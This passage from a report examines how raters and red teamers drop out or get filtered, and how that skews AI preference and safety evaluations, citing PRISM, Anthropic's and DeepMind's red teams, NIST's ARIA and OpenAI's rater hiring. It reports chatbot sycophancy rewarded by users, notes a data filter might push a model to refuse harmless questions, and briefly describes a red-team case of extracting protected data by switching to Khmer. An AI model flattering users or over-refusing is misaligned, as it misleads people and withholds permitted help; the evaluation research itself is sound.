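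User feedback then failed to reveal the problem. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the full release, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' response.

There is no evidence that the ratings favored flattery because some users didn't rate responses. OpenAI doesn't say who gave the ratings or how many users did. The ratings could have favored flattery even if everyone had taken part, because people often like flattery when they receive it.

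Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations for those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over their personal decisions. The flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much lower where users had visibly acted on Claude's advice and often regretted it, for example after sending a message it had written. Many people will regret such a message only after closing the chat, so their thumbs-up stays in the data.

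The same study shows why trends in voluntary feedback are hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations that were flagged rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have become more vulnerable or more open about their problems. Alternatively, Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people pressed thumbs-down to report them, and emotional conversations made up a larger share of those still being rated.

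A model doesn't automatically learn raters' preference for such answers. Anthropic's researchers also tested a standard reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit this behaviour from a chatbot. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses did not much change how often the behaviour occurred.

### Paid raters who came back

Paying people to rate every response removes the choice of whether to give feedback. PRISM, the dataset in which more educated participants asked more often for truthful answers, was collected this way. In late 2023, its researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific. Participants filled in a survey, then talked with AI models and rated answers from up to four models for each opening prompt.

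At least 71 people (about 5%) left PRISM after completing the survey, without contributing a conversation. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 7,978 of PRISM's 8,011 conversations, covering 1,396 participants. The 33 excluded conversations could have come from at most 33 of the other 104 people who completed the survey.

After each conversation, participants said how much various qualities had mattered to their choice, and they could also skip a quality by marking it "not applicable". When they were free to discuss anything, they chose this option 21% of the time for whether the response reflected their values. Skipping a question this way doesn't necessarily lose information, since values may not be relevant to a request for a recipe.

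Two years later, 530 of the 1,500 took part in a follow-up, which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, describe. It took 52 minutes on average and paid £12 an hour. The people who returned had much the same education as the original group, except at the very bottom:

| Highest education | In PRISM | Returned | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 878 | 317 | 36% |
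| Some university, no degree | 236 | 82 | 35% |
| Vocational | 125 | 44 | 35% |
| Finished secondary school | 209 | 79 | 38% |
| Did not finish secondary school | 43 | 5 | 12% |
| Everyone, including 9 who didn't say | 1,500 | 530 | 35% |

The share with a degree rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.8%. People who hadn't finished secondary school returned only a third as often as everyone else. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that suggests because this group was picked out after the figures were seen. The least educated also stood out in the German experiment. But some of the people who didn't return may have left Prolific during the two years, so they didn't necessarily turn the study down.

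This loss hardly affects an average over all participants. The group fell from 2.9% of the sample to 0.9%, so even if its members differed from everyone else by 20 percentage points on some question, the average would move by only 0.4 points. Recruitment left a larger gap than dropout did, because PRISM recruited so few people with little schooling, and only five of them remained after the follow-up.

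The sample's age mix changed more than its education mix. The share of people under 25 fell from 20% to 15%, and the share aged 55 and over rose from 20% to 26%. Part of this may be because participants were two years older. The change could still affect a ranking of models, since raters in HUMAINE disagreed more across age groups than across political or ethnic groups.

The follow-up is also a better test of whether missing votes explain flattery, because participants had to rate all four of the models they talked to. They still rewarded flattery. Each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100, after controlling for the response's length and other traits. Models trained on the original PRISM ratings were also more sycophantic than models without that training. Getting every user to rate would therefore probably not have prevented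 OpenAI's mistake.

PRISM offers some evidence that raters agree more than they disagree, which would make reversals rare. Kirk and colleagues compared a model trained on everyone's ratings with one that also adapted to each person. Participants rated the adapted model only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues found that information about a participant improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what raters in general prefer improved them by 1.11 percentage points.

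Both results probably understate how much people differ. Participants varied consistently in how much they cared about a response's length, for example, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure individual tastes well. An average over 1,500 people, most of them with degrees, could also look like broad agreement even if the 43 who left school early wanted something else.

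## Red teams and safety ratings

How dropout affects a safety test depends on the test's purpose. A developer may want to find the worst behaviour a determined person can get out of a system, or to learn how often ordinary users come to harm. In both cases, somebody has to judge whether each response counts as harmful.

NIST (2025), the American standards agency, tested worst-case and ordinary use separately in a pilot evaluation called ARIA. Red teamers tried to break an application's rules, while field testers used the application much as they would in daily life. According to NIST, field testing can show "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction did good or harm. Red teaming can't show this because nobody knows how often real users behave like red teamers.

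### Why a red team need not be representative

Suppose a system has one serious flaw, and each red teamer has some probability q of finding it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people finds it is

1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

If people who had no chance of finding a flaw drop out, the red team can still find it, but if the only member who would have found it leaves, the team misses it. Dropout can therefore make the worst case look milder than it is, but never more severe. But the share of attacks that succeed is an average, so it can rise when unskilled attackers give up.

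A red team therefore needs skill and variety more than it needs to resemble the public. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a report from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how one participant needed more than an hour to extract protected data from an app in English, while the same app released its data immediately in Khmer. A team without a Khmer speaker would have thought the app much safer than it was, even if the team matched the population on age and education.

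### Anthropic's red team of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early red team in unusual detail. Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, 307 from MTurk and 17 from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The workers held open-ended conversations with AI models, tried to make them say harmful things, and produced 38,961 attacks.

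Only 115 of the 324 red team members filled in a demographic survey. The paper reports that 66% of them had at least a college degree (its table gives 74 out of 115, or 64%), compared with 32.9% in the US census. The 209 people who didn't answer are a bigger source of uncertainty. The share for the whole team would be 23% if none of them had a degree and 87% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people with more schooling tend to answer surveys more often, as the 2016 polls showed, so 66% may be too high for the full team.

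Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so the researchers couldn't link anyone's traits to their attacks and couldn't check whether graduates tried different attacks from other people or succeeded more often.

### People who stay but do little

About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Participants worked in sets of five conversations and could choose whether to do another set. Someone who stopped after one set had finished everything they agreed to do, so nobody would count them as a dropout, but they had almost no influence on the data.

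Uneven effort can change a sample as much as quitting does. Suppose half of a red team has degrees, and that graduates make 30 attacks each while the others make 10. Graduates are half of the team but produce three quarters of the attacks. If y is some feature of a person's attacks, such as how often they succeed, then averaging over attacks rather than people introduces an error of

bias = Cov(n, y) / n̄

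where n is the number of attacks a person makes and n̄ is its average. This is the formula for dropout bias with effort in place of response propensity. A person who never starts has an n of zero, and a person who loses interest early has a small one, so quitting is just the extreme case of doing little.

When a small share of people write most of the attacks, the dataset is also less informative than its size suggests. If each person's attacks all resembled each other, an average over attacks would be only as precise as one from a smaller team whose members contributed equally. To find the size of that team, square the total number of attacks, then divide by the sum of the squares of each person's number of attacks. Treating the 50 busiest people as equally active, and the other 274 as equally active, gives about 77 people. The true figure would be lower, because activity also varied within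 both groups.

None of this seems to have affected the paper's main comparisons. Ganguli and colleagues assigned people to models at random, and the differences between models hardly changed when they reanalysed the data to account for very active and very skilled participants. The variety of the attacks is more doubtful, for reasons that keeping every participant to the end would not have fixed. Nobody on the team tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's own staff found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the dataset. MTurk workers also earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, regardless of quality, and some reused one template repeatedly.

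The most active participants may have had more influence on what counted as harm. At each turn, participants saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, using their own idea of harm because Anthropic deliberately gave no definition. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and used it to make other models safer. If the choices were as concentrated as the attacks, the reward model largely reflected about 50 people's ideas of harm.

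### Giving people their targets

A developer can limit the influence of the busiest participants by deciding what each person attacks. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. They recruited 313 people; 225 attacked a model and 286 rated the results, and most did both. Attackers received computer-generated instructions specifying which safety rule to target and, for hate speech or stereotypes, which demographic group to lead the model to disparage. They chose the specific topic themselves.

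When attackers are assigned targets, a few prolific people can't fill a dataset with their favourite subject, though they still contribute more of the attempts and their skill still affects the success rate. Google DeepMind's 225 attackers produced 8,360 conversations, an average of about 37 each, compared with 120 each in Anthropic's team. Google DeepMind also paid for time rather than output, so participants gained nothing by rushing.

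STAR aimed for an even spread of people by gender and ethnicity rather than a representative sample. The researchers wanted members of a group to judge attacks on that group, so a small minority needed to make up a larger share of the team than of the population. They also assigned half of the attacks on each group to its own members. Medical professionals rated conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs.

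Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, which preserves a minority view that a majority vote would discard. But matching raters to conversations that attack their own group makes each rater harder to replace. If a study has only four raters from some group and one quits, it loses a quarter of its evidence about how that group sees attacks on itself.

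### Who takes part now

Public exercises have since opened red teaming to more people, though mostly to those with relevant skills. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the red-teaming part of the ARIA pilot, which took place online in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. But the organisers specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers, software engineers and policymakers, among others. The paper doesn't report how many of the 457 went on to attack a model, so readers can't calculate a dropout rate.

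For a follow-up event, the organisers chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers, the top 7% of a self-selected group. This makes sense for finding the worst case, but it would be a poor way to learn what happens to ordinary users, who are unlikely to score that high.

Singapore held its first red-teaming exercise in late 2024, with more than 350 participants in nine countries, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Experts in culture, languages and AI did the in-person part. The 2026 exercise had just over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries and offered prizes to the best performers. Prizes may attract strong competitors, but they give participants who are doing badly little reason to continue.

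People who do red teaming as part of their work tend to be highly educated. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners in eight countries. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Nonresponse was a problem here too, since only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part, compared with 19 of the other 60 people. That difference could be chance, but it left a sample made up mostly of academics. Of the 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories the study identified, 73 came at least partly from academia. People who do red teaming aren't necessarily experienced at it, though. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of 17 people working in or near red teaming in China, more than half had done it for less than a year.

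So professional red teams include few people with little schooling even before anyone drops out. When the goal is to find a model's worst behavior, this matters only if those people would find problems that others miss. They might, for instance by asking for help in ways a computer scientist wouldn't think of, but none of these studies tests that.

### The strain of the work

People can also drop out of red teaming because it is unpleasant. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes 20 people from stereotyped groups who tried to draw harmful responses out of a model. Nineteen completed the 45-minute session, and one asked to stop ten minutes early. Participants rated effort highest among the task's demands, above mental demand. One early exit is too little evidence to estimate how often people leave. But if the people most hurt by such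 responses tend to leave first, the study loses those who could best explain the harm.

Surveys of participants' wellbeing can also miss people who quit early. Anthropic hired Upwork freelancers to review some of the 2022 attacks and sent them an optional wellbeing survey after they had completed ten tasks. Those who answered generally reported more positive than negative feelings. Anyone who found the first few conversations too upsetting to continue would not have received the survey.

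Automation avoids this strain and the risk that testers quit, and most published red teaming now uses it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 automated approaches and 38 that relied on people. But people still write the automated attacker's instructions, and a person or another model still has to decide which attacks succeeded.

### Who decides what is harmful

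People often disagree about whether a response is harmful. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge each of 1,000 attacks on the five-point scale that the attackers had used to rate their own success. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was weak, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa rose only to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

Some disagreement about safety follows raters' backgrounds. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Black raters were more likely to call it unsafe (16 of 23, or 70%) than White raters (9 of 25, or 36%).

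Whether missing raters would change the majority verdict depends on who else is in the pool. If all 23 Black raters had quit, the share calling the conversation unsafe would have fallen only from 59% to 56% (45 of the remaining 81), because most raters from other minority groups also called it unsafe. If the study had recruited only the White raters, the share would have been 36%, which would have reversed the verdict.

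Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and the effect of race was less clear across their whole dataset of about 101,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. Race alone made no clear difference once they held other traits constant, but it did in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call conversations unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Age also mattered, although the paper is inconsistent about whether older or younger raters were stricter.

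Education was largely unrelated to the ratings. The exception was Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education, who were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe. But the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference, and the study had only ten Indigenous raters in total. The estimate is too uncertain to treat as a finding about these raters, but it is a reason to recruit more of them.

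Apart from that uncertain exception, education mattered as little here as in Pei and Jurgens's ratings of Reddit comments, so losing less educated raters should barely change the average rating. Neither dataset is enough to tell whether this holds for people who left school early. Homan and colleagues grouped them with high school graduates, and the combined group had only 50 raters.

Researchers can also remove people from a study. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable, about 11% of those who took part. They looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or took an unusually short or long time, then inspected each case by hand. These checks are a reasonable way to catch careless work, but strict versions can have the same effect as selective attrition because they can also remove people who sincerely hold a minority view or read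 slowly.

Small rating teams hide how contested a judgement is. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) analysed 990 of these conversations, each rated by about 40 people. For around a quarter of the conversations, the safe and unsafe votes were nearly balanced. Developers often use only three to five raters per item, so one person dropping out can change the label. If opinion is evenly split, three raters chosen at random will all agree a quarter of the time, and the dataset will record a unanimous verdict.

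Some of the disagreement comes from raters changing their answers. Nineteen raters judged conversations in two rounds, four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Keeping more people in a study would preserve their different views, but it wouldn't make individual raters more consistent.

### Harm in ordinary use

Red teamers look for problems in topics that ordinary users seldom raise. Weidinger and colleagues sorted four sets of conversations by topic, including one of real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with 1.3% of STAR's conversations and 0.5% of Anthropic's. Another 13% fell into a group about software or image analysis, which contained no STAR conversations and only one from Anthropic.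 The flagged set is also incomplete, because it includes only problems that users noticed and reported.

Field tests should fill that gap, since everyone who takes part supplies a conversation whether or not they complain. The ARIA pilot tested three applications this way: a travel planner, a television guide that was supposed to avoid spoilers, and a meal planner. NIST scored each from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The scores for broken rules came from trained annotators reading the conversations, while the overall scores also included answers that the testers gave in a questionnaire:

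| Application | Broken rules, red team | Broken rules, field test | Overall, red team | Overall, field test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.87 | 3.42 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 5.40 | 3.26 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 4.24 | 2.50 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

All three applications broke their rules less in ordinary use than under attack. But the television guide's overall score was worse in ordinary use, because field testers gave it poor marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying, even though its score for revealing spoilers was zero. It may have avoided spoilers by telling people too little. Red teamers answered different questions, so the two overall scores don't measure quite the same thing.

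Dropout also affects the two kinds of evidence differently. If a frustrated field tester closes the application and skips the questionnaire, annotators can still read the conversation, but the tester's opinion is lost. If the least satisfied users of the television guide had done this, its overall score would have looked better even though the conversations were the same.

### When the average errs

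Safety averages understate harm when the people most likely to be harmed are missing. Suppose half of those who start a user study are less educated, and that 12% of them would receive harmful advice, compared with 8% of the others. These figures are invented, but such a gap is plausible if models treat real users with less education as Claude 3 Opus treated some simulated ones. The overall rate would be 10%, but if 74% of the less educated and 40% of the others drop out, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the rate among those who finish would be 9.2%.

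That error is small because education is only loosely related to harm in this example. Dropout causes a larger error when the harm itself makes people leave. If 10 of every 100 people who start receive harmful advice, and 60% of them quit compared with 30% of everyone else, then 4 harmed and 63 unharmed people finish. The measured rate of harm is then about 6% instead of 10%. Matching the finishers to the population on education wouldn't correct this, because harmed people are underrepresented in every education group.

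The average can also err in the other direction. Many studies count the harm that people report, and someone has to notice a mistake before reporting it. Suppose that the less educated notice 40% of the harmful advice they receive, while the others notice 80%. With the original dropout rates of 74% and 40%, the results would be:

| | Less educated | More educated | Everyone who started | Those who finished |
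|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received harmful advice | 12% | 8% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Reported harmful advice | 4.8% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

Dropout has lowered the actual rate of harm in the sample but raised the reported rate. A developer who relied on reports would think the system slightly more dangerous than if no one had dropped out, though both reported rates are well below the actual rate. Having experts read every conversation would avoid this particular problem.

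A study also overstates harm if satisfied users leave early because they already have what they need. It can overstate harm to the public if it excludes people who refuse to use chatbots. If 10% of users receive harmful advice but only half of the population uses the system, the rate for the whole population is 5%. As with preference ratings, whether to include non-users depends on what the developer wants to know.

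Dropout can also hide rare harms without moving the average much. In the German experiment, 82 people with the least schooling entered the AI arm and about 21 finished. If a system seriously misled 3% of such people, a study that kept all 82 would have a 92% chance of including at least one case, compared with 47% for a study that kept only 21.

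## Where paid and platform-recruited raters differ

People who rate AI responses for money have a reason to finish that people answering a pollster's phone call usually lack, but pay doesn't stop them from leaving. Most of those who quit Zhou and Fishbach's experiments or the German AI task gave up a fee, and METR lost developers while offering $50 an hour. Rating is also tiring, like a long questionnaire. In its course material, AAPOR (2026), the pollsters' association behind the review of the 2016 polls, lists fatigue, boredom and confusion as influences on people who label data, and warns that repetitive work can make the problem worse. It also cites an experiment in which the share of "offensive" labels ranged from 52% to 59% across five designs of a labelling task, so results can move by several points for reasons other than dropout.

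Developers' rating projects differ from surveys mainly in when they lose people. A survey has most of its losses at first contact, while a rating project has usually excluded most of the public before anyone sees a task.

### How OpenAI chose its raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on a reward model, to train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI found candidates through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers, and hired about 40 as raters.

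Candidates flagged text that might be sensitive, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and ranked several responses to the same prompt. The researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored each reply out of 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. The researchers chose among candidates subjectively, but looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average writing score of 6.

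A cut-off like this can turn a small difference in judgement into a large difference in who gets hired. Suppose the test has 40 comparisons and candidates must match the researchers on at least 30. Someone who agrees with them 80% of the time in the long run has an 84% chance of passing, while someone who agrees 70% of the time has a 31% chance. If candidates are split evenly between these two groups, the 70% group gets only 27% of the places.

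Joining the platform is a hurdle too, and the effects multiply. Suppose that less educated people are half of the population, that they are half as likely as others to sign up, and that they agree with the researchers 70% of the time while others agree 80% of the time. For every more educated person hired, the project hires

0.5 × (0.31 / 0.84) ≈ 0.18

less educated people, so they make up about 16% of the raters. In the earlier hypothetical example, where 74% of the less educated and 40% of the others quit, they still made up 30% of those who finished. Yet here nobody has quit. A low dropout rate is therefore poor evidence that raters resemble the public, because people who never got the job can't abandon it.

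Real gaps in agreement may be smaller. In the American studies, education made little difference to ratings of offensiveness and safety, so the flagging test may have excluded few people for reasons linked to schooling. The writing test seems more likely to have favoured graduates.

The raters OpenAI selected appear to have been mostly graduates. Nineteen answered a voluntary survey: seven had a master's degree, ten had an undergraduate degree, two had stopped at high school, and none had less schooling. That puts 89% of respondents with a degree, but if the team had exactly 40 members, the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 95%, depending on the 21 who didn't answer. More than two fifths of those who gave a nationality were Filipino or Bangladeshi, so the raters differed from OpenAI's American users in more than schooling.

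Ouyang and colleagues say the law prevented them from hiring on demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which groups they could judge. Two years earlier, another OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had argued that a model's raters should include people it will affect. Hiring raters who agree with the researchers makes that harder.

### What is known about later hiring

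Anthropic screened raters differently in 2022 but also ended up with mostly graduates. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that the company recruited mainly American MTurk workers with the site's "master" qualification, selected the most prolific, and did not filter them by agreement. More than 70% had a degree. Selecting the most prolific workers removes people who try a task once and don't come back, but they would not be counted as dropouts.

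Chalkidis examined the public documents for six model families and found that developers disclose little about how they select raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. OpenAI gave no further details of its hiring from GPT-4 onwards. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says only that outside platforms engage and manage the workers. In its first Gemini report, Google mentions considering gender, age, race and ethnicity for some data projects, but the passage doesn't mention education.

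Researchers who write about RLHF tend to expect educated raters. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says raters are supposed to have "a qualified level of education" and excellent English. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that researchers typically prefer a minimum qualification. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says the choice of raters depends on the goal, and that a helpful and harmless chatbot needs raters from varied backgrounds.

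None of these works counts raters by education over time, so they can't show how far hiring has moved towards specialists with degrees. Such a move would make sense for medicine or programming, and Google DeepMind has already used medical professionals to rate medical conversations. Hiring more specialists would also further reduce the share of less educated raters, even if no one dropped out.

### When one rater leaves

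A small team of contractors can produce a large dataset. OpenAI's reward-model data covered 51,094 prompts, or almost 1,300 for each of 40 people if they shared the work equally and only one person ranked the responses to each prompt. Each prompt had four to nine responses, which form 6 to 36 pairs, so the average rater would have supplied at least 7,600 comparisons, less any ties.

Losing one person barely affects a survey of 1,000 people, but it can shift the results from a small pool of raters. If 40 raters do equal work and one gives scores that average 20 points above everyone else's, losing that rater lowers the overall average by half a point. Collecting more ratings from the other 39 doesn't undo that. If the two high school graduates in OpenAI's survey were the only raters without degrees, that group would have lost half its influence if one of them had quit.

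A company can replace a rater who leaves, which keeps the headcount steady and makes the loss hard to see. But a replacement who has to pass the same tests tends to resemble the remaining raters more than a random member of the public would.

OpenAI's contractors also had better working conditions than people in a one-off online study, so more of them probably stayed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an onboarding process and a shared chat room where contractors could ask questions. All 19 people who answered a satisfaction survey were glad to have done the task, but this survey, like Anthropic's wellbeing survey, probably missed people who had already left.

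Rating projects often have no comparison group, so bias from dropout can't cancel out between groups as it sometimes does in an experiment. The developer gets a skewed sample of raters rather than a false treatment effect.

A developer can still find a false difference between models if different pools of people rated them. Suppose strict raters call 12% of a model's responses harmful and lenient raters call 6% harmful. With equal numbers of each, the average is 9%. If half of the strict raters leave before the next model is rated, and that model is equally safe, its measured rate will be 8%. The developer could mistake this drop for an improvement in safety. Having the same people rate both models at the same time would avoid the error.

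### When researchers remove people

Excluding someone's answers affects a dataset the same way as that person quitting. In the formula for dropout bias, p therefore becomes the probability that someone finishes multiplied by the probability that the researchers keep their answers.

In *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023) argue that checks on attention, speed and accuracy can disproportionately remove people who are low in conscientiousness or have many symptoms of ADHD. They call the hidden result a "shadow" bias. One of their examples is a visual search study that took an hour a day for five days. It enrolled 19 people and excluded two for low accuracy and four for moving their eyes or muscles too much. Siritzky and colleagues consider those exclusions necessary, but point out that the excluded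 people may have had something in common, such as trouble sustaining attention. Few researchers would list that possibility among a study's limitations, though they routinely report an age limit.

Some filters test skills that people learn at school. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), researchers paid workers on CloudResearch Connect to write answers to instructions and compare responses. To filter out poor written answers, they asked how many Rs there are in "strawberry", how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, and how to cook a dish from eggs, tomatoes, salt and oil. These questions are a sensible way to choose people who will write examples for a model to imitate, but would be a worse way to choose people for a study of public preferences. Someone who struggles with the babysitting sum can still tell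 which answer is easier to follow.

The case for filtering is strongest when the answers are fake. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short lesson on persuasion tactics helps people tell true claims from false ones. Three people got into the survey through a leaked link, using made-up Prolific IDs. Removing them from the sample of 752 changed the p-values of two secondary tests of the lesson from 0.20 and 0.33 to 0.047 and 0.039. The exclusions were plainly right, but they show how much removing a few people can change a result, and Guo and colleagues rightly describe the two tests as unstable.

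Careless answers are often less damaging than fake ones. Suppose that 70% of careful raters prefer response A to response B, and that a fifth of the pool clicks at random. Response A gets

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

so it still wins by a wide margin. Random clicking pulls a vote towards a tie but doesn't change which response most people prefer. Careless raters can change the winner if they lean one way, for example by marking everything harmless to save time. A filter can also change the winner if it removes people who sincerely disagree with the researchers. Checking the direction of careless answers therefore matters as much as counting them.

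### The filter that changed the verdicts

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The data came from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States used a 100-point scale to rate how harmful it would be to answer each prompt helpfully.

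Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into types of harm, such as self-harm or loss of privacy. For each rater and each type, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the scores within that type / variance expected in a random set of the same person's scores

A value near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within one type of harm as across all types. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and labeled each prompt harmful or not by majority vote, with a cutoff of 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11.

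Some of the ratings appear unreliable. One person scored two prompts 100 and 0, although both asked, in different words, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. In PRISM, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If people have no settled opinion, keeping their answers adds noise without representing anyone's views.

But this measure of inconsistency can't separate carelessness from careful distinctions. Someone who gives every question about self-harm a score of 95 will look strict, and will tend to look more consistent than someone who gives a mild question 10 and a dangerous one 90. This could help explain why the more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average. If so, the filter would select people who judge by topic, and a model trained on their ratings might refuse too many harmless questions.

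The filter also removed half of the raters, and the flips involved few prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model. Until someone tests that, the 18.6% is evidence that exclusions can change safety labels, but not that the new labels are more accurate.

Less-educated raters were not noticeably more inconsistent. In a model of 97 raters, the coefficient for education was 0.008, with a standard error of 0.009, and other traits predicted little either. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore probably change the education mix little, but it would make the dataset's judgements stricter. Checking that each education group still has the right share of the filtered sample would not reveal that the judgements had become stricter.

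### Dropouts whose education is hidden

Researchers often can't tell whether less-educated people were more likely to leave a study on Prolific. In the misinformation experiment, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned American adults to one of five briefings and paid them $7.50 for a session that most finished in about half an hour. Two briefings taught persuasion tactics and took longer, and 15% of the people assigned to them dropped out, compared with 8% in the other three.

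Of the 91 people who left after assignment, 86 had "returned" the study, Prolific's term for cancelling participation. Prolific hides the demographics of these participants, and the survey's own demographic questions came at the end, so the researchers had no answers from them either. Education was similar across the arms among those who finished, which is mildly reassuring, but the researchers couldn't compare them with those who left.

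The missing information could conceal a large difference in dropout by education. In the two longer arms, 285 people finished and 52 left, and these counts are consistent with very different dropout rates for people without college. Suppose 57 of those who finished had never been to college. If 10 of those who left hadn't either, about 15% of people without college dropped out, much the same as everyone else. If 26 hadn't, the rate was 31%, compared with 10% for everyone else.

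The German researchers could measure the education gap because their participants had filled in an earlier survey. A platform that records its members' education could supply similar figures without naming anyone, such as how many people at each level withdrew from a study. Without such figures, researchers who report no education gap in dropout may have been unable to detect one.

### Whether raters should represent users

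A shortage of less educated raters is a problem only if the developer needed them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority on the public's behalf. In the last role, their decision gives the developer a reason to follow it even if the developer disagrees.

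The roles call for different people. Raters who extend the designers' judgement should think like the designers. Those who give evidence about facts need relevant knowledge. Evidence about a community's views usually requires a cross-section of that community. Authority requires random or representative selection too, because an unelected group has no other claim to decide for everyone, and the developer must also agree to be bound. The example questions here are Coyne's:

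| Raters' role | Example question | Is a lack of less educated raters a defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | No |
| Give evidence about facts | Is this advice on medication dosage correct? | Only if they know or notice things that others miss |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Yes, if their views differ from other people's |
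| Exercise the public's authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Yes, even if their views are the same |

The last two rows differ in a way that the formula for dropout bias doesn't measure. Losing less educated people doesn't bias an estimate of public opinion if they hold the same views as everyone else. But a group that claims to decide for the public has a weaker claim if a large part of the public is absent, whatever views the missing people hold. Giving more weight to the few less educated members might therefore correct an estimate without fully restoring the group's authority.

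The case is less clear for questions of fact. A pharmacist is a better judge of a dose than a random person. But Coyne also draws on the argument that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. Someone who reads with difficulty may notice that correct instructions are easy to misunderstand. To catch such problems, a developer needs some raters in such situations, though not necessarily in proportion to their share of the population.

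OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". For that purpose, the 75% agreement test makes sense, and having few or no early school leavers is not a defect. Coyne notes that the hiring process nevertheless mixed raters' roles, because OpenAI also asked candidates which groups they could judge sensitive speech about. That question is a way to find knowledge the researchers may lack, but the agreement test tends to exclude people who have such knowledge.

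An unrepresentative team of raters can be a problem even when their job is to extend the designers' judgement. Designers may want the chatbot to behave as the community would like, which is a natural aim for a company selling to the public. Coyne points out that raters then need to track the community's views rather than the designers' tastes, so it matters if some groups are missing from the team.

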